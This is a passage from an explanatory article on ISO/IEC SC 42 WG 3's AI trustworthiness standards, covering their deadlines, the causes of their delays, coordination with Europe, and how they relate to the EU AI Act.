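| Bias | TR 24027 (2021): ways to measure and assess bias | TS 12791 (2024): ways to treat unwanted bias in classification and regression |
| Robustness | TR 24029-1 (2021): existing methods for neural networks | IS 24029-2 (2023): how to use formal methods to prove robustness |
| Ethics | TR 24368 (2022): overview of ethical and societal concerns | TS 22443 (in development): guidance on addressing them |
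| Control and oversight | TS 8200 (2024): framework for controllability | IS 42105 (in development): guidance for human oversight |

The later documents do not replace the earlier ones. TR 24027 covers bias in AI systems generally, while TS 12791 covers only systems that sort things into categories or predict numerical values. Someone concerned about bias in a text generator may therefore find the older report more relevant.

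SC 42 can approve a follow-up project before the earlier document in the series is published, as it did with 24029-2 and 42105. The ethics follow-up started after the TR was published, and ISO lists it as a draft TS, the version that goes to the final ballot.

Not every subject results in an IS. Of the four in the table, only robustness has a published one. SC 42 can later convert a TS into an IS by revising it, if two-thirds of the P-members voting approve.

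## What delays projects and how to judge their progress

WG 3's projects often miss their deadlines, for reasons ranging from slow editing to coordination with Europe. Filip's October 2024 report is the most detailed public record of these delays and gives the planned dates, deadline and problems of each project.

The report also shows how WG 3 divided its 41 online meetings since April 2024. Nine dealt with ideas that SC 42 had not yet approved as projects, and the roadmapping group had six, so more than a third of the meetings concerned possible future work. A project without meetings is not necessarily in trouble. The specifications on bias and explainability had none because experts had already settled the comments on both. The bias specification came out that same month, but the explainability specification took another 11 months.

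### How to compare the dates

To judge a project's progress, a reader needs its approval date, timeframe, limit date and current stage. The timeframe is the development period SC 42 assigned to the project, which was 18, 24 or 36 months under the older rules. Adding it to the approval date gives the limit date, the last permitted day for publication. Projects also have target dates, which are usually earlier, and Filip's report gives the limit dates in brackets after them.

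TR 42106, a report on benchmarking the quality of AI systems, shows how the comparison works. The project was approved on 4 May 2023, with a limit date of 4 May 2025. WG 3 planned to send out the committee draft on 24 October 2024, about 27 weeks before the limit. Consultation usually takes eight weeks, compiling the comments up to four and the final ballot eight. That left about seven weeks for resolving comments, editing and publication, so a delay was already likely. In June 2026, more than a year after the limit, ISO still listed the report as awaiting publication.

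The table applies the same comparison to all nine projects in Filip's report. Most of the deadlines are limit dates from October 2024, but those for 25059 and 25029 are the target dates SC 42 set that month when it extended both projects. The publication dates for the two specifications come from ISO/IEC JTC 1. The date for 12792 is that of its European edition, which iTeh Standards' *November 2025* (2025) announced. The other entries come from ISO's list as of 22 June 2026.

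| Project | Subject | Approved | Deadline | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS 6254 | Explainability | February 2021 | 10 November 2024 | Published September 2025 |
| TS 12791 | Unwanted bias | February 2022 | 14 February 2025 | Published October 2024 |
| IS 12792 | Transparency | February 2022 | 14 February 2025 | Published by November 2025 |
| TR 42106 | Benchmarking | May 2023 | 4 May 2025 | Awaiting publication |
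| IS 24029-3 | Robustness | August 2023 | 21 August 2026 | DIS vote closed |
| IS 42105 | Human oversight | August 2023 | 20 August 2026 | Final draft (FDIS) registered |
| TS 22443 | Ethics | September 2023 | 5 September 2025 | Draft TS registered for final ballot |
| IS 25059, second edition | Quality models | March 2024 | 1 September 2026 | DIS vote closed |
| IS 25029 | AI-enhanced nudging | April 2024 | 20 April 2027 | DIS vote open |

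Five of the nine deadlines had passed by 22 June 2026, and only TS 12791 had met its deadline. SC 42 may have given some of the other projects more time since October 2024, but they would still be late by the earlier plan.

Revised dates can make a late project look punctual. ISO registered the DIS for 25029 on 10 April 2026, ten weeks before it was due on 20 June (ISO, 2026). The original date was 31 January 2025, so by that measure the DIS was more than 14 months late. Judging a project's progress therefore requires the original dates as well as the current ones.

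Catalogue entries also need careful reading. "Close of voting" means that a ballot has ended, not that the draft has passed. National catalogues can lag behind ISO's. DIN's still listed the human oversight standard as a DIS after ISO had registered the final draft. Project numbers can change too, as when the specification on verification and validation went from 17847 to 42119-3.

### Slow editing and too few contributors

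TS 6254, on explainability, had a limit date of 11 February 2024. The project made good progress at in-person meetings in Berlin and Vienna, and the experts resolved the comments on the committee draft with what Filip calls "strong consensus". But putting the agreed changes into the text was complicated, and further editorial problems delayed the final ballot. A nine-month extension moved the limit to 10 November 2024, but the document did not appear until September 2025, 19 months after the original limit and about four and a half years after the project was approved.

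The length of TS 6254 may have added to the work. iTeh Standards lists it at 69 pages, compared with 24 for the specification on bias. SC 42 has recognised that editors need more help. Its *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) lists training new editors and keeping up quality as challenges of the committee's growth. At the October 2024 plenary, it also asked its committee manager to consider adding terminology to the editors' training.

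The third part of the robustness series, 24029-3, was short of contributors. Between the two plenaries of 2024, WG 3 held only two meetings on it and cancelled two others. SC 42 had already extended the project's timeframe to 36 months by internal ballot. Filip's report has a question mark after the new date for the committee draft, and its target for the DIS is still four months before that date. The plan was therefore no longer coherent, because the DIS comes after the committee draft.

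The report also wrongly lists formal methods, the subject of part 2, as the subject of part 3. ISO's page for the draft shows that part 3 covers statistical methods. ISO (2025) registered the DIS on 2 December 2025, more than three months after the deadline for that stage. When ISO listed the vote as closed in June 2026, the project had less than nine weeks until its publication deadline. If the text needed a final draft, the six-week vote on it would have left less than three weeks for everything else.

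The shortage could get worse as SC 42 takes on more work. It had 44 active projects in September 2024 and 61 a year later, while its plans for both years list "800+" experts, a rounded figure that could hide some growth. Even so, anyone proposing a project should first find people willing to write it, since approval does not guarantee that they will turn up.

### Schedules that were too short

The standard on AI-enhanced nudging, 25029, began in JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Nudging means steering people's choices through the way a system presents them. Because a European draft already existed, the international project started with only an 18-month timeframe. The committee draft was due on 5 June 2024, about two months after approval.

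The project fell behind schedule during the first international meetings. National bodies had submitted difficult comments during the ballot on the proposal, and the experts agreed to major changes to the draft. Staff had to transfer the text by hand from the European drafting system to ISO's, and the editor's details were wrong when the project arrived. In October 2024, SC 42 extended the timeframe to 36 months, with the United Kingdom abstaining. ISO (2025) shows that the committee draft consultation closed on 31 October 2025, nearly 17 months after the planned date for the draft.

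At that plenary, SC 42 also extended the schedule for the second edition of 25059, the quality model for AI systems, from 24 to 36 months. The revision has to update references to SC 7's standards and add a model for AI services. Filip described the draft as good but the situation as "complex", and thought the 24-month schedule was still feasible if the project reached the committee draft stage by the end of 2024. The United Kingdom objected to the extension, but the resolutions of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 do not give its reason. The extra time proved necessary, since the committee draft consultation did not close until 21 June 2025, according to ISO (2025).

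The project then did better against its revised plan. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025) shows that the European vote on the DIS closed on 12 March 2026. If the vote ran for the usual 12 weeks, it opened in December 2025, more than two months before SC 42's new target. arc42's undated software quality page, *ISO/IEC 25059*, refers to a final draft, so the project may have advanced since June 2026. But CEN gives a publication date of 18 July 2027, more than ten months after SC 42's target.

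Short timeframes have been a problem across SC 42. At its two plenaries in 2024, it changed the timeframes of at least eight projects, seven of them to 36 months. The single 36-month limit in the October 2026 rules therefore matches what many projects already needed. It should stop proposers from choosing an optimistic schedule and asking for more time a few months later. Delays in specifications become more serious under the new rules, which allow extensions only for International Standards and would have denied TS 6254 its extra nine months.

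### Coordination with Europe

The Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN and the Frankfurt Agreement between IEC and CENELEC govern how international and European committees share work. Both aim to prevent two committees from writing separate standards on the same subject. One side can lead the drafting while both vote on the same text at the same time in a parallel ballot. If both votes succeed, the document becomes an international and a European standard together.

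Both agreements matter to WG 3 because SC 42 belongs to ISO and IEC, and JTC 21 belongs to CEN and CENELEC. The nudging standard is one of the two committees' shared projects. DIN (2026) names WG 3 as the international group responsible for it and a JTC 21 working group as the European one.

A shared text can take longer because it has to satisfy more people. SC 42 extended the schedule for TS 12791, the specification on unwanted bias, to 36 months to allow a second final ballot with JTC 21. The second ballot passed with one vote against, and the document came out two months before its revised target.

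The transparency standard, 12792, had more trouble. Filip attributes about two months of delay to administrative problems with the committee draft. The project then had to leave the Online Standards Development platform, where the experts were drafting, because the platform could not handle a parallel ballot with CEN. The European edition came out in November 2025, about nine months after the limit. Filip does not say how much time the change of tool added, so it may explain only part of the delay.

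SC 42 has not settled how to apply the agreements. Its 2024 and 2025 business plans both list the agreements' applicability as a challenge, and the later plan reports only "continued discussions" with the ISO and IEC secretariats and the leadership of JTC 1. In October 2024, SC 42 asked its group for cooperation with JTC 21 to consider whether to change how it worked or disband and leave the decisions to internal ballots. A proposer who wants a European edition should raise it at the start, since changing course later can mean holding another ballot or moving the draft to a different system.

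### What the AI Act needs from a standard

The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as risk management, transparency, human oversight and robustness. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Harmonised standards are European standards that the European Commission has requested and whose references it has published in the EU's Official Journal.

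For this to work, someone has to be able to check whether a company has followed the standard. An assessor can verify a requirement to record every time an operator overrides the system, but an instruction to "consider suitable human oversight" leaves too much open. Much of WG 3's work is closer to that kind of instruction. TS 6254 describes methods of explanation and helps readers choose among them, and the risk management standard, 23894, gives guidance. Even 12792, which does specify something, classifies information about AI systems to help people identify what others need to know.

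The difference is clearest in human oversight, where JTC 21 was developing a separate document, EN 18229-3, while WG 3 was completing its guidance. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes EN 18229-3 as containing requirements as well as guidance, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft was available for comment in the United Kingdom on 30 July 2026, according to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from BSI, the British national body. Enrico Panai, WG 3's editor for the nudging standard, is also involved in the European document.

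Europe uses some of WG 3's documents. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) records the adoption of TR 24029-1, the overview of robustness, in December 2023. The transparency standard followed in 2025, and the drafts of 25059 and 25029 are going through European votes. But adoption as a European document does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists "None" under directives or regulations for the nudging draft in *prEN ISO/IEC 25029* (2026), so the draft currently has no listed link to the Act, though that could change.

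WG 3's documents can help a company understand the subjects the Act covers, choose methods and describe its systems consistently. A company that needs the legal presumption should check that the standard is referenced in the Official Journal, because having "EN" in the standard's title is not enough.

### Overlapping projects

When two groups want to cover the same subject, SC 42 can set up a liaison, form a joint working group or leave the work to one of them. Functional safety went to JWG 4, the joint group with IEC's SC 65A, where the follow-up to WG 3's report became a three-part series, TS 22440. The April 2024 resolutions of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 set a publication target of 1 April 2026, but by June 2026 the three parts had only completed their committee draft consultations. JWG 4 also has to coordinate a joint ballot with SC 65A and JTC 21.

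Testing was more contentious. In 2024, SC 7 proposed a new standard on testing machine learning systems, although JWG 2, its joint group with SC 42, was already working on AI testing. SC 42 saw "significant overlap" and preferred that the project not go ahead. It suggested adding anything missing to the existing document, and asked that JWG 2 take the new project if JTC 1 approved it anyway. Later that year, SC 42 agreed to combine JWG 2's work in a single series, 42119. One part has now been published. The part on verification and validation had an extended deadline of 10 July 2026, but on 22 June ISO still listed it as waiting for a second final ballot, which takes eight weeks.

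Security was simpler, because WG 3 leaves it to SC 27, and SC 42 has a group for cooperation with that subcommittee.

Human oversight still borders on WG 4's work on human-machine teaming, which concerns how people and AI systems carry out tasks together. A document on who should take control when a system fails could belong to either group. WG 4 is now developing a framework for teaming, 25589. ISO also lists a project, 25880, that will set requirements for how organisations implement teaming. That project is close to the management side of oversight, for which WG 3 kept a study open in 2024. Anyone proposing a project on how organisations supervise AI should speak to both groups and to SC 40, the JTC 1 subcommittee for IT governance, whose work Filip wanted the WG 3 proposal to build on.

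Groups can use the same word differently even when their projects don't compete. Filip lists explainability, interpretability, transparency and automation among the terms that need coordination. A conflict over a definition can affect several documents, so it helps to check SC 42's vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, before drafting.

### Is three years too long for AI?

The case against a three-year process is that AI can change a great deal before a document appears. In April 2024, for example, SC 42 gave 36-month timeframes to two amendments that would add generative AI to its vocabulary and to its framework for machine learning. Both were still drafts in June 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and SC 42 had already started a second amendment to each document. Even TS 12791, which met its deadline, does not cover text generators.

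The argument for taking time is that these standards are voluntary and depend on wide support. The nudging project shows how international review can improve a draft. WG 3 removed processes for self-assessment and outside audits from the European draft's scope, because ISO expects its standards to set requirements without prescribing who should check them. It also replaced a set of "methodologies" with a single one, so that readers would not have to choose between methods. An 18-month schedule would have left little time to find and fix such problems. Making a standard more widely usable can also take longer, as the second ballot on TS 12791 with JTC 21 suggests.

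The time spent reaching consensus accounts for only some of the delay. Slow editing held up TS 6254, a shortage of contributors held up 24029-3, and administrative problems held up 12792. None of these delays gave any national body more time to consider a draft.

Shorter ballots would not help much either. The default consultations and votes take up only about a quarter of a 36-month project for an International Standard, and about an eighth for a specification without a committee draft. A national body that wants faster standards would therefore help more by supplying experts and experienced editors than by asking for shorter votes.
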